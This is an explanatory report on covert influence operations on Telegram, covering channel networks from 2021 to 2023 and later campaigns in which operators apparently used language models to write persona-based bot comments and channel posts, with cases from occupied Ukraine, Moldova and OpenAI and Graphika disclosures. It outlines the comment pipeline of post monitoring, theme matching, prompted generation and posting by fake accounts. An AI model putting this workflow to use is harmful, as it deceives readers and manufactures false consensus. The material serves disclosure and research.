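# AI-generated content and influence operations on Telegram

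## What is a Telegram channel network, and how did influence operations use one before AI?

Telegram is a messaging app that the Russian entrepreneur Pavel Durov launched in 2013. People use it for private chats and to follow public feeds of news and opinion, called channels. A channel network is a set of channels that one source runs or supplies, openly or covertly. Governments, news companies and activists have them, and so do some influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. Since 2024, investigators have caught several such operations using generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request. Before that, people ran the networks largely by hand for years.

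### How Telegram works

Only a Telegram channel's owner and any administrators the owner appoints can post in it, but any number of people can subscribe. *Who trusts Telegram in wartime Ukraine*, by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, credits this free one-to-many broadcasting with turning a private messaging app into a major distributor of news. A group is a shared chat where members write to one another. A channel owner can also open a comment section under each post, where any user can write comments that every reader of the channel can see.

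The word "bot" has two meanings here. A Telegram bot is an automated service that Telegram permits and labels. A channel owner might use one to collect messages from readers. A comment bot is a fake user account, run by software, that posts comments under a person's name.

A forward is a post that someone passes on from one channel to another. The copy shows the name of the original channel, and readers can tap the name to open it. Forwards are the main way channels find new readers. *Digital occupation*, a report by the company OpenMinds and the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, explains that Telegram has no home feed in which users easily come across unfamiliar channels. TikTok and Facebook use software to show people posts from accounts they have never heard of, while Telegram users mostly see the channels and chats they have already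 joined. They find new ones through a forward, a link in another post, a search by name or a friend's recommendation. Since late 2023, Telegram has made new channels a little easier to find by suggesting similar ones to people who join a channel.

Telegram also offers a public programming interface, or API, through which outside software can read public channels and operate accounts. Operators can use it to automate posting, and researchers depend on it to study channels. DFRLab and OpenMinds used it to download 2.9 million comments from 110 channels, and other DFRLab teams used it to trace which channels forwarded which posts. TGStat, a commercial service, shows when each channel was created, what names it has had and how its subscriber count has changed.

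### Who uses it, and where it carries the news

Telegram's user figures come from the company itself. In March 2025 its founder, Pavel Durov, said it had "significantly over" 1 billion monthly users, and that the average user opened the app 21 times a day and spent 41 minutes in it, according to Kun.uz's *Telegram surpasses 1 billion active users, closes in on WhatsApp's dominance* (2025). In July 2026 the company was still giving a figure of more than 1 billion, according to a Reuters report in the Irish Examiner, *Russia charges Telegram founder Durov with facilitating terrorism* (2026).

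Ukraine is the clearest example of a country that gets its news on Telegram. In an August 2025 poll of 2,000 adults by the sociological group Rating, 52% named Telegram as a source they read, ahead of YouTube and Facebook, according to UNN's *Telegram leads among news sources for Ukrainians*. In 2026, the firm InMind surveyed 2,520 residents of cities with more than 50,000 people for the media organisation Internews Ukraine. According to KP.UA's *№1 четвертий рік поспіль*, 87% got news from social networks, and 82% used Telegram, more than any other platform. The most popular single news source was Truha, a commercial network of Telegram channels, which 19% listed among their top three. The television channel 1+1 came second with 9%. Truha began in 2019 as a small local feed in Kharkiv and now has dozens of national and regional channels with a combined 10.3 million subscriptions.

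Telegram's audience in Russia is harder to gauge, because the authorities throttled the app and then blocked it in early 2026. The number of people in Russia who used its Android app at least once a month grew from 91 million in September 2025 to 114 million a year later, according to figures from the analytics company Digital Budget in CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026). Yet Telegram's daily reach there fell by half between January and May 2026, according to BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут* (2026). Both can be true if many people kept the app but opened it less often.

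News reading has dropped more sharply still. In *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июле 2026 года* (2026), a poll by the independent Russian Levada Center (Левада-Центр), 13% of respondents got news from Telegram channels, down from 28% in February, while 55% got it from television. Telegram's remaining news readers were more often aged 25 to 39, from Moscow, or critical of President Putin. An April survey gave a much higher figure, reported in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly half of Russians continue to use Telegram for news despite blocks* (2026). The two surveys probably asked different questions, since the Levada figure was already 28% in February. By either survey, Telegram was a leading news source in Russia when most of the networks below took shape, and it is a weaker one now.

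### The terms investigators use

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts or channels acting together while posing as independent. Facebook popularised the phrase from 2018, using it as a reason to remove networks of fake accounts regardless of what they posted. Because the definition depends on conduct, ten channels that one office runs under separate invented identities meet it even if every post is true. Channels that repeat the same false story may not meet it, since their owners may be independent people who believe the story.

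Manufactured consensus is the false impression, created by many fake personas, that most people share a view. The idea comes from the researcher Samuel Woolley. DFRLab and OpenMinds apply it to Telegram's comment sections, where readers can easily mistake similar comments for local opinion.

The Breakout Scale rates an influence operation by how far it spreads beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo, an investigator of such operations, proposed it in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, and OpenAI's investigators later used it to rate operations that had misused the company's models. It has six levels:

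- Category 1: the material stays on one platform, inside the community where the operators placed it.
- Category 2: it spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any.
- Category 3: it spreads among real users on several platforms.
- Category 4: it leaves social media, and mainstream news outlets repeat it.
- Category 5: celebrities, politicians or other people with large followings amplify it.
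- Category 6: it provokes a policy response or some other concrete action, or carries a call to violence.

A post that only sister channels forward stays in category 1, no matter how many times they forward it. The scale measures spread, not whether anyone believed the message.

### Open propaganda and covert networks

Much of the pro-Kremlin material on Telegram is posted openly. The state news agency RIA Novosti, the state television presenter Vladimir Solovyov, and war bloggers such as Semyon Pegov, whose channel is WarGonzo, all post under their own names. Their posts may be false, but they are not influence operations in the sense used here, because readers can find out who is behind them.

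Covert channels hide who runs them. In February 2021, a year before the full-scale war, Ukraine's security service said it had exposed a network of political channels overseen by Russian military intelligence, the GRU. It arrested people who had allegedly created and run the channels to stir up tension and protests in Ukraine. *Another battlefield* (Buziashvili, Châtelet and colleagues, 2024), DFRLab's study of Russian Telegram, recounts the case. The attribution relies on one side in the conflict, though an intelligence service is also one of the few bodies that can trace an anonymous channel to its owner.

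A large grey area lies between the two. Buziashvili and colleagues report, citing TGStat data, that about half of the hundred largest Russian channels were anonymous. Some owners used their anonymity as a selling point by presenting themselves as insiders. Anonymity does not prove that a channel is part of a political operation. The Russian authorities have accused some anonymous owners of extorting money from people and companies in exchange for leaving them out of negative stories.

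Ukraine has its own covert trade in paid posts. *8 out of 10 top Telegram channels in Ukraine post mudslinging content* (2026), by the Ukrainian media watchdog Institute of Mass Information, examined the country's ten most popular channels in August 2026. Eight carried posts with the marks of smear campaigns against politicians and businessmen, though the style of the posts doesn't prove that anyone paid for them. Most of the operations that investigators have documented on Telegram are still pro-Russian, and so are the examples from before generative AI.

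### The networks of 2021 to 2023

These networks are now historical because the Russian audience has changed since the block and operators have new tools. They are the baseline for judging what AI added.

The open channels grew first. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it blocked Western social media, and Western governments blocked the websites of Russian state media. Both decisions pushed Russian outlets and readers towards Telegram. That March, the Russian digital ministry advised government agencies to open accounts there. The research company Mediascope counted 25.5 million active Telegram users in Russia in January 2022 and almost 48.8 million a year later.

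Buziashvili and colleagues tracked the fifteen largest Russian channels over the same period. Together the channels drew nearly 16 billion views in 2021, 95.5 billion in 2022 and 109 billion in 2023. RIA Novosti's views almost tripled over the two years, to nearly 30 billion. Solovyov's rose twentyfold to 20 billion, and those of Readovka, a pro-Kremlin news site, rose 91-fold to 17.85 billion. Those three channels drew more than 60% of the 2023 total. A view is counted when a post appears on a screen, so one person scrolling through twenty posts adds twenty views, and billions of views could come from far fewer regular readers. The fifteen channels routinely reposted one another. WarGonzo and some other pro-war channels lost subscribers after their first surge, and the decline continued into the spring of 2024.

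During the first weeks of the invasion, more than a hundred pro-Kremlin channels appeared in occupied Ukraine, while the Russian authorities blocked hundreds of Ukrainian websites there. Some posed as local media, and others carried messages from Russian-backed administrations. According to DFRLab, the Ukrainian data journalists at Texty found in 2022 that every occupied township and community had been given a channel that claimed to offer local news but posted mostly Russian propaganda. Residents had few other sources to check it against, because Russia had also cut Ukrainian television and moved people onto Russian telephone and internet providers. The owners quickly abandoned some of these channels, but by 2023 the Ukrainian civic group OPORA counted over six hundred channels in the occupied territories, including ones run by administrative bodies and individuals, and ones for buying and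 selling goods.

These channels were part of a larger system. Russia set up information ministries in the occupied regions, which ultimately took their tasks from the Kremlin and also ran news outlets and other social media pages. One organiser, Alexander Malkevich, started three television stations in three months. The channels didn't have to be very persuasive to be useful to this system, because they had taken the place of the local paper.

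Other networks targeted audiences abroad. In March 2023 DFRLab published *Networks of pro-Kremlin Telegram channels spread disinformation at a global scale*, a study of fifty-six channels aimed at more than twenty countries in over ten languages. The channels' names showed how they were organized. Thirty-five used some form of "Info Defense", eleven "Surf Noise" and ten "Node of Time", usually with a country or language attached.

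The investigators then checked whether the channels behaved as their names suggested. Through the API they gathered 45,054 posts that the fifty-six channels had forwarded between 24 February 2022 and 17 January 2023, and TGStat supplied 12,593 more that other channels had forwarded from them. They mapped these forwards across 3,871 channels and used software to find groups that amplified one another closely. Thirty-four Info Defense channels formed the tightest group, forwarding one another's posts across languages. Someone had opened eleven of the Info Defense channels on the same day, 13 October 2022, which also suggested that they were connected. In December 2022, a Portuguese channel dropped the Info Defense name and became "Node of Time Português", linking two of the networks.

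A central channel, @InfoDefense, published material that the national channels passed on. The Spanish channel did this 74 times and the English one 71 times. The central channel also gathered versions of one video with captions in eleven languages. A pinned message in Russian asked readers to translate and spread the posts.

This evidence shows coordination well but is weak evidence of who paid for it. DFRLab linked Surf Noise to NVP ROKOT, a Kremlin-approved programme that gives volunteers military training, and noted that the Russian embassy in Bulgaria recommended its main channel to readers. However, DFRLab named no state sponsor for the network as a whole. The operators had also done little to hide the links between their channels, and the shared names made it harder for the channels to pass as independent.

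In June 2023 DFRLab described a looser arrangement in *Coordinated Telegram channels aggregate anti-Ukrainian news from around the globe*. Nineteen Russian-language channels, with names such as "Warsaw Mermaid", "Lithuanian Auditor" and "Istanbul Wolf", each gave Russian readers selected news from a particular country or region, usually news that reflected badly on Ukraine or the West. Most seemed to have different administrators, who called one another colleagues and congratulated one another on reaching subscriber milestones. The channels published digests linking to the rest of the group and forwarded each other's posts; the other eighteen forwarded posts from "Balkan Gossip Girl" at least 311 times. They also forwarded posts from Rybar, a large Russian military channel, 607 times. DFRLab raised the possibility that the channels were managed by Rybar or by a news agency linked to Yevgeny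 Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, but said that this needed further investigation. Like-minded writers promoting each other's channels could produce much the same pattern.

### What this way of working required

To run the network, people had to find each story in the foreign press, choose it for its slant and write it up in Russian. The busiest of the nineteen channels, "American Number", published almost 7,000 messages between March 2020 and April 2023, about six a day if it ran for the whole period.

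To reach foreign audiences, the operators also needed writers in each language, and the Info Defense network clearly had too few. Its Italian video used the wrong grammatical article, its Spanish voiceover had what seemed to be a Russian accent, and its Arabic contained so many errors that DFRLab suspected machine translation, a technology much older than today's chatbots. The operators publicly asked for translators, editors and help with distribution. DFRLab took this, together with low readership, as a sign of limited resources. Fifteen of the fifty-six channels had not posted for at least a month. Another channel that the Surf Noise network drew on, devoted to video clips in different languages, had better Chinese, German and Persian, apparently because people who knew those languages had done the work.

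Accounts were a smaller but recurring expense. Opening a Telegram account takes a phone number and the code sent to it (SMS verification), and sellers offer these codes in bulk. Losing a channel does more damage than losing an account, because the channel's subscribers are lost too. The owner of @surf_noise1 said that Telegram had suspended the channel's predecessor after a campaign of mass complaints from Ukraine, and the owner had to start again under the new name in January 2021.

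The hardest part was finding an audience. Telegram had no home feed to bring readers to a new channel, so the channel depended on events or on forwards from channels that already had readers. @surf_noise1 gained 8,677 subscribers between 24 and 25 February 2022 and another 12,706 on 26 February, because the war in Ukraine had begun and Russians wanted news of it. Without such an event, an operator could build an audience slowly or post in the comment sections of other people's channels, where there were already readers.

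## How do AI-written comments work inside other people's channels?

Besides offering a ready-made audience, commenting under other people's posts has the advantage that Telegram treats a new account's comments like a long-standing subscriber's. On Facebook or X, a fake account has to look important to the software that ranks posts as well as to people. *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram* (Kireev, Mykhno et al., 2025) explains that Telegram users see messages in the order they arrive.

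Operators also lose little when a comment account is removed, because it has no subscribers. In the network that DFRLab and OpenMinds studied, new accounts appeared within days of each wave of removals.

The aim is often to create a false impression of consensus. DFRLab and OpenMinds cite evidence that online comments can shape opinion during a crisis, and that the dominant view in a discussion emboldens people who share it and discourages others from speaking. If so, comments can work without changing anyone's mind, by making readers who disagree feel outnumbered and keep quiet.

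The drawback for the commenter is that the channel owner chooses the subject, and the next post may be about a missile strike, a power cut or the weather. Operators once had to pay people to write suitable replies, or paste in ready-made text that fitted badly. A language model, an AI system that generates text from an instruction called a prompt, can write a new reply to every post.

### From a new post to a published comment

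Kireev and colleagues recorded the older method in the summer and autumn of 2023. They collected 17.3 million messages from 13 political, news and entertainment channels, and for two months they captured comments as they appeared, before moderators could delete them. They found more than 6,000 propaganda accounts, which almost never started a conversation. The accounts waited for a message or post that mentioned a topic like Putin, Zelensky, cryptocurrency or feminism, then replied with a text from a shared stock.

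The replies often ignored what the person had written. When one user complained that Russia was sending even arms factory workers to the front, an account answered with a passage about Ukrainian paramilitaries. The accounts also repeated long texts word for word, which real users rarely did. Kireev and colleagues declined to say how far the accounts were automated. They also found a smaller, separate network that spread pro-Ukrainian propaganda in the same way.

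dev.ua's *Russian bot farms use AI to pretend to be humans* (2025), a summary of an investigation by the Ukrainian publication Ukrainska Pravda, describes what the process looks like with AI. Combined with what other investigators have found, the sequence runs as follows:

1. Software monitors a set of channels and registers each new post.
2. It compares the post with a list of themes that the operators want to promote, and picks the closest one.
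3. A language model receives the post, the theme and sometimes a description of an invented person, and writes a comment to match.
4. One or more fake accounts publish the comments under the post.

Software that replied to trigger words already did a crude version of every step except the third. According to dev.ua's summary, the process now needs very little human work, and the organisers' hardest task is teaching the software which message belongs under which post. The summary also says the software is learning quickly and making fewer mistakes, but it includes no error counts. Most of the sequence is inferred from finished comments, but investigators have seen some of the writing step directly, because one of the companies whose models the operators used has published what it found.

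### Bad Grammar, 2024

OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (May 2024) describes a network that the company had linked to individuals from Russia and banned from its models. The name refers to the network's faulty English. The operators first had the models debug code that would apparently let them post to Telegram automatically. They then asked for replies to particular posts, in Russian or English, and at least a dozen Telegram accounts seem to have published the results. OpenAI matched its models' output with public comments on Telegram.

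For English comments, the operators prompted the model to write as invented Americans of different backgrounds and from both political camps, while for Russian comments they mostly gave it a theme and no character. Sometimes several personas commented on one post and contradicted each other. OpenAI suggested that the operators wanted to attract particular audiences or to deepen divisions.

The comments covered the war in Ukraine, the politics of Moldova and the Baltic states, and American politics. Those in English often began with the day's news and ended by arguing against American support for Ukraine. The network concentrated on a few channels. In a sample from February 2024, it tried to reply to three channels twice as often as to the next ten together. One of the three, @SGTNewsNetwork, posed as the channel of a conservative American veteran, but Meta had traced it to Iran, so in at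 least one channel the network was commenting on another covert operation's posts.

The operators could also change subjects quickly. After the attack in Moscow on 22 March 2024, for which Russian authorities detained four Tajik nationals, a new group of accounts began urging unity between Tajiks and Russians and respect for Russian law.

The network was small, and OpenAI put it in category 1 of the Breakout Scale, the lowest. Its comments were usually a minority of the replies under a post, so they did little to create the appearance of a majority. OpenAI could only see what the operators did with its own models, and they may have used others. But its evidence that a language model wrote the comments is much stronger than any an outside researcher can get from reading them.

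### Occupied Ukraine, 2024 to 2025

For a study published in July 2025, DFRLab and OpenMinds had to work from the comments alone. They searched 2.9 million downloaded comments for accounts that posted unusually often or repeated identical texts, especially texts that other accounts were also posting, and found 3,634. They then looked for these accounts in an archive of 4,500 more channels, mostly based in Russia, and added 144 channels associated with occupied regions. The accounts posted 316,790 comments in the channels for the occupied territories between January 2024 and April 2025.

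The researchers used software to group similar comments, then merged the groups by hand into 69 themes. They labelled 3,450 comments themselves and sorted the rest with keyword searches and OpenAI's GPT-4. The largest theme by far was criticism of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and the rest of its leadership, with 48,044 comments. Others were more local, including aid to residents (10,576 comments), restoring the water supply (9,591) and support for curfews (309). The accounts pushed much the same themes in channels based in Russia, but praise for Russia was almost twice as common in the occupied territories.

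The researchers sorted the comments into 69 themes, and the operators' own list may have been quite different. But the comments changed over time as if someone was working from a list. In early April 2024, comments about repaired infrastructure, restored utilities and new jobs began to appear together, along with a group of accounts that worked mainly in the occupied territories. Praise for Russia's fight against corruption nearly stopped before and after Putin's re-election in March 2024. Some bursts of comments followed events, such as the attack in Moscow and Ukraine's offensive into Russia's Kursk region. In the occupied territories, most peaks followed the launch of a new campaign instead.

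The researchers inferred the use of AI from the writing. Many comments were grammatical but absurd, and some accidentally criticised Russia. A person with poor Russian could also write nonsense, but would probably make grammatical mistakes too, so the researchers thought it highly likely that a machine had written the comments and nobody had proofread them. That argument is reasonable for the odd comments, but it gives little evidence of whether AI wrote the sensible ones.

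Copying was still common. Only 106,598 of the 316,790 comments, about a third, were unique. Various accounts posted the same warning of a third world war 103 times. Most comments didn't respond to other commenters.

One account, @nieucqanoberr, worked quite differently. On 11 May 2024, the only day it was active, it posted 1,391 comments in 65 channels and chats between 09:49 and 23:47, about one every 36 seconds. It replied to earlier messages, adjusted its arguments to each conversation and covered 40 of the 69 themes. About a quarter of its comments mentioned Zelensky. No person could have read and answered that many conversations that quickly, so software must have chosen the themes as well as posted the comments.

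### Moldova's election, 2025

In an analysis reprinted by the Kyiv Post (2025), OpenMinds next examined Moldova, which held a parliamentary election on 28 September 2025. The main contest was between the pro-European Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS), allied with President Maia Sandu, and opposition parties friendlier to Russia. OpenMinds collected 253 Moldovan channels, 88 of which had open comment sections. Using software and human checks, it found 462 bot-like accounts in 76 of those 88. Between 1 July and 15 September, these accounts wrote 62,229 comments, or 12.8% of all comments in the channels studied.

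The comments accused Sandu and PAS of selling out the country, causing hunger and dragging Moldova towards war. They also portrayed the coming election as rigged, and at least 1,800 called for street protests. A few of the accounts had been active all year, but their output jumped after 15 July. Most accounts wrote only in Russian, though 57 also posted repeatedly in Romanian.

Bots' share of comments averaged 12.8% but varied widely between channels, exceeding half in 16 of them. Bots stood out most where few people commented. One July post on @balkancentre had fewer than 400 views but 95 bot comments, all different and all about election fraud, and 18 of them used the word "farce". On 13 September, a single account left 2,815 comments under one post about Sandu's working visit to Italy. Those comments made up about 4.5% of the network's output over eleven weeks, so a malfunction can noticeably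 inflate a network's total.

OpenMinds concluded that the accounts belonged to a Russian operation rather than Moldova's own opposition. Three-quarters of them, 347, had also written in Russian and Ukrainian channels, where they attacked Zelensky and repeated Russia's demands in peace negotiations. Eight had appeared in channels from occupied Ukraine and overlapped with networks OpenMinds had studied before. A Moldovan party would have had little reason to pay for that. The pattern suggests an operator with Russian aims, but it doesn't show who gave the orders or paid.

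The network grew as the vote approached. The Odessa Journal's *How Kremlin bots attacked Moldova on election day* reports an updated OpenMinds count of 584 accounts. These accounts posted 3,797 comments on election day, the highest daily total of the monitoring period and nearly five times the July-to-September average. They urged people to vote for pro-Russian parties and promoted an AI-generated video attacking Sandu. Almost all the comments were unique, though many shared stock phrases such as "It's important to understand".

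People were also paid to do similar work by hand in the same election. DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) describes a network of paid activists, organised by district, that worked to shape opinion in Moscow's favour while hiding its ties to the political bloc of Ilan Shor, a pro-Russian oligarch who fled Moldova in 2019. Each activist had to produce a fixed number of posts or comments a day. Managers held audio calls at 8 p.m. every night and used openly labelled Telegram bots to assign tasks and collect the links that determined each person's pay.

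### OrdinAIry People, and what followed

In late 2024, Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found another set of accounts, which it described a year later in *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025). The set included more than 500 Telegram accounts, still active in December 2025, that commented in several languages from a pro-Russian, anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western viewpoint. The operators probably used language models both to write the comments and to build the personas. Each persona, such as an American living near the southern border or an Arab immigrant in the United States, suited particular divisive issues. Some accounts published the prompt along with the reply, which is the closest outside researchers have come to the kind of evidence OpenAI had.

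Graphika lists the same target audiences (the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Moldova and the Baltic states) as those listed for Bad Grammar. That may be more than a coincidence, although they are obvious targets for any pro-Russian operation. Graphika also treats OpenMinds' Moldovan accounts as part of the network it was tracking, and several accounts in the study of occupied Ukraine had appeared in an earlier DFRLab investigation. The published cases therefore can't simply be added together, and there may be far fewer operations than reports.

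Comments played a smaller role in a more recent case. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described operators who prompted ChatGPT in Russian, told it to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian, and posted the results on Telegram, Substack, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Most of these texts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts whose website carried copied and misattributed academic articles. The replies to strangers that OpenAI describes appeared on Substack and usually asked people to follow the institute. On Telegram, the operators put more effort into their own channels.

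### Why rain became a political issue

The channel @gagauznewsmd once posted that it was raining in Comrat, the capital of Gagauzia, an autonomous region in southern Moldova. Bots wrote all thirteen comments under the post, and each one tried to use the rain to attack Sandu.

The Kyiv Post reprint quotes four. The first complained that Sandu "even controls the weather to make life worse for the people". Another contrasted the rain with sunshine in Moscow and called it her gift for Europe Day. A third accused her of starving the country and giving it water instead of bread. The last advised readers to forget the rain and be glad that there was no war yet, since Sandu was putting all her energy into conflict. (Europe Day falls in May, so the post is probably older than the July-to-September comments that OpenMinds counted.)

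These comments make more sense as the output of the four-step sequence than as anyone's opinion. The software had to find a theme for the post, and judging from the network's output, its list covered Sandu, PAS, poverty, war and the election, but not the weather. A person would have skipped the post. The software apparently either couldn't skip it or failed to, so the post went to the language model with the usual accusations attached. The model produced several fluent, varied comments that all mentioned the rain and reached the required conclusion.

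OpenMinds wrote that the bots adapted to the context of posts and earlier comments, while Graphika wrote of the wider network that "Prompts focus on topics, not context." Both descriptions are right in a sense. The comments refer to the post, so the model must have received its text or a summary of it. But the instructions determined in advance what the comment would argue, and nothing in the process checked whether the post was a sensible place to argue it.

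The four quoted comments also mix themes of hunger, war, misrule and hostility to the EU. The prompts may have supplied a general list of grievances and let the model choose, or different accounts may have had different instructions. The comments alone aren't enough to tell which.

The operation also posted too many comments. One sour joke about Sandu and the rain could have come from a real resident, but thirteen in a row with no one else in the discussion look coordinated. Whatever assigned the comments seems not to have checked how many accounts had already commented or whether any real person was there.

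Graphika's examples from other places and languages have the same fault. On 12 December 2024, a channel about Latin American immigration to the United States reposted a video of a Peruvian policeman who had dressed as the Grinch for a drug raid in Lima. Within minutes the network had posted 28 comments. They treated the Peruvian raid as proof that the American government had the wrong priorities, and some brought up Ukraine. Under a skincare advertisement, the same accounts left 45 comments about the war between Israel and Hamas and about American immigration policy.

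The old method would probably have avoided these embarrassments, because an account that responds only to the word "Putin" would not react to a weather report. A language model can link almost any post to almost any grievance, so operators can comment in many more places, but their comments are also more likely to look ridiculous.

The examples don't establish how often this happens, because investigators tend to quote the strangest comments they find. Readers are also less likely to notice an automated comment about election fraud under a post about the election. The operators may not have minded the failures much, because a failed comment costs almost nothing and they had tens of thousands of others.

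### Did AI make the comments less repetitive?

A network's uniqueness rate is the share of its comments that are not word-for-word copies of one another. It was about a third in the channels from occupied Ukraine and 95% in Moldova. dev.ua cites the difference as evidence that bot farms now use AI to copy less and adapt more.

Other studies from the same period fit that account. DFRLab's *How inauthentic accounts exploit Telegram comments to spread anti-Ukrainian narratives*, published in December 2024, examined more than 580,000 suspicious comments, mainly from that autumn. Copying was widespread. The texts of eleven comments from the busiest account also appeared in 247 other comments from 163 accounts. One sentence accusing Zelensky of being unwilling to give up Western money appeared 99 times, in channels as far apart as a local one for Rostov, in Russia, and "Sanya in Florida".

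DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign sows anti-Europe division in Moldova* (2025) describes a campaign that ran on Facebook and Telegram from October 2024 to March 2025. On Telegram, 146 accounts posted 9,189 comments, all linking to the same channel. The campaign reused at least twelve message templates, and one appeal to stop Sandu appeared word for word 95 times. Less than a year later, the accounts that OpenMinds tracked in Moldova hardly ever repeated themselves. Even the account that left 2,815 comments under one post wrote 2,620 different texts.

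This evidence suggests that operators moved from copying towards rewriting during 2025, but the two headline rates can't prove it because they come from campaigns with different channels, dates and purposes. The accounts in occupied Ukraine spent fifteen months reassuring people about the same water pipes and clinics, which gave operators more chances to reuse text than eleven weeks of election news would. The earlier Moldovan campaign had another purpose, since all its comments advertised one channel.

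How researchers found the accounts matters at least as much. DFRLab and OpenMinds treated repeated identical comments as one of the signs of a bot, so their sample was bound to contain many copies. The tool behind the December 2024 study also looks for clusters of similar comments and for accounts that repeatedly share unoriginal text. A network whose accounts never repeated themselves could have operated in the same channels and attracted much less notice. For Moldova, OpenMinds describes its method only as a combination of algorithmic detection and human verification. If that method relied less on copies, it would have found accounts that repeated themselves less, even if the operators' behavior hadn't changed.

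The timing is also less clear-cut than it appears from the two percentages. Bad Grammar was writing replies to individual posts by early 2024, and @nieucqanoberr was doing so at high speed that May, in the middle of the period that produced the lower rate. Operators already had the technique, but it is unclear how widely they used it. A monthly uniqueness rate for the channels in occupied Ukraine would be a better test, because the channels and the detection method would stay the same.

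A high rate alone doesn't prove that comments are AI-written, because paid activists who write their own comments would also have a high rate. An operator can raise the rate without making new points, as the Moldovan network did when it repeated the same few accusations in thousands of different sentences.

### How much of the conversation comes from bots?

In December 2025 Andriy Kovalenko, who heads the Centre for Countering Disinformation at Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, gave a much higher figure than 12.8%. He said during a telethon, a joint news broadcast by Ukrainian television channels, that Russian bot farms were responsible for more than 67% of comments, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The war on Telegram* (2025).

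The claim varies within the article. The headline attributes 67% of comments in the Ukrainian segment of Telegram to AI. Further down, the figure applies only to comments on channels with more than a million subscribers, and those comments come from Russian bot farms, which may not use AI for every comment. The narrower version seems closer to what Kovalenko meant. He also said the share had doubled since 2024, which would put it at about a third that year.

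The report doesn't list the channels, dates or number of comments behind the figure, or explain how the centre told bots from angry subscribers. Kovalenko's staff may have good data, including intelligence they can't publish, but readers can't check the figure from the report.

Measured shares are far lower than two-thirds, though none of the measurements covers the same channels. In the Russian and Belarusian channels that Kireev and colleagues monitored in 2023, propaganda accounts wrote between 0% and 5.4% of the messages, and between 1.3% and 4.6% in the three channels with more than a million subscribers. The researchers also checked the most popular Ukrainian channels that July and found no Russian-speaking ones with this kind of propaganda. Much may have changed by the end of 2025, but a rise to two-thirds would have been enormous.

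In Moldova, bots posted most of the comments in 16 of the 76 channels where OpenMinds found them. They were most conspicuous where few real people commented. To supply most of the comments in a channel with over a million subscribers, an operator would have to post more than a much larger crowd every day.

The best recent measurement for Ukraine comes from YouTube. Romanyshyn, Mikhalkov and colleagues (2026) analysed 94 million comments posted during the full-scale war on 116 large Ukrainian channels, in *Фабрика суспільної думки. Як діють боти на українському Ютубі*, a study for the Ukrainian data journalists at Texty. They identified 42,000 bots, which made up 1% of the accounts and wrote more than 8 million comments. They put this at about one in nine comments in their database, although it is closer to one in twelve of the full 94 million. Not all of the bots were Russian. Some mocked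 Putin, and others praised the channel to promote it. But 68% left at least one comment that repeated Kremlin talking points or otherwise served Russian aims, and 56% of the videos had at least one such comment.

Researchers can count only the bots they recognise, so the true shares on YouTube and in Moldova are probably somewhat higher than measured. Kovalenko's figure is about five times the Moldovan one, but without a published method, readers cannot tell how much of the gap comes from worse conditions in Ukraine and how much from a looser definition of a bot.

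## How is AI used to run the channels themselves?

Investigators have caught operators using AI to write and translate posts, make logos and profile pictures, summarise what a set of channels has published, produce video, and draft plans and sales pitches. Running a channel takes more material than commenting under other people's posts a few sentences at a time, because the owner needs a name, a picture and something to post every day in the readers' own language.

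Nobody outside an operation can see all the ways it uses AI. An AI company can read what a user asked its model to write, but it often can't tell how the text reached a channel or what the user did with another company's model. Outside researchers can read every public post, but they have to infer which tools the operators used from the posts' writing and timing.

### Thirty-nine channels for Moldova's regions

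In May 2024, someone opened thirty-nine Telegram channels named after parts of Moldova, including Gagauzia and the breakaway territory of Transnistria. Each posed as a local channel. DFRLab's *Telegram network seeks to manipulate Moldova’s local political discourse*, published in March 2025, linked them to Ilan Shor, the oligarch whose political bloc had ties to the paid activists in Moldova's 2025 election. The channels had just over 17,000 subscribers in total, an average of about 440 each.

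Every channel wished its readers good morning and good night, usually with a picture of an animal, a landscape or a local landmark. Software adapted the posts by adding the name of the place. The channels also posted community news, entertainment and politics. They dismissed President Sandu's fight against corruption as theatre, blamed rising prices on the government's Western ties and promoted Shor as an alternative. Of the 41,967 text messages that DFRLab collected, 19,327 dealt with geopolitics. DFRLab thought the greetings kept the channels active in followers' feeds and made the politics less conspicuous.

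A channel for the capital, Chisinau, supplied much of the material. Its messages consistently had 38 forwards, matching the number of other channels in the network. Nearly 12,000 posts were synchronised to the second, and more than 2,500 messages were identical, excluding short greetings.

These patterns are strong evidence of central control but little evidence that the operators used generative AI. An ordinary script can publish the same post in thirty-nine channels at once or add a town's name to a ready-made greeting, and operators could do both long before chatbots.

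DFRLab identified the profile pictures as AI-generated and also found signs of AI in the Romanian text. Many posts appeared in both Russian and Romanian, and the Romanian contained mistakes that a native speaker would be unlikely to make. One good-night message addressed readers formally, switched to the informal form in the next sentence and used a masculine pronoun for the feminine word for "week". The same mistakes appeared in several channels. DFRLab concluded that the network had probably used advanced language models to adapt Russian texts.

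The grammar is weak evidence for that conclusion. Older translation software that handles one sentence at a time makes the same sort of mistake, and the repetition suggests only that the operators translated the text once and copied it. One failed translation is stronger evidence. The part of the post that should have been in Romanian repeated the Russian text with small changes. "Rushed" had become "jumped", and a shorter word had replaced the full name for a drug treatment clinic. Translation software doesn't usually reword a text in its original language, but a language model that mishandles an instruction to translate might, and so might a careless human editor. The faulty post went out in several channels, so apparently nobody checked it first.

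DFRLab could see only what the channels published, so it couldn't identify the software behind them. It had firmer evidence of their origin. TGStat listed Russia as the location of channels in the network. The channels also promoted a website that purportedly held dossiers on Moldovan politicians, officials and judges, and its domain registration led to a company in Moscow.

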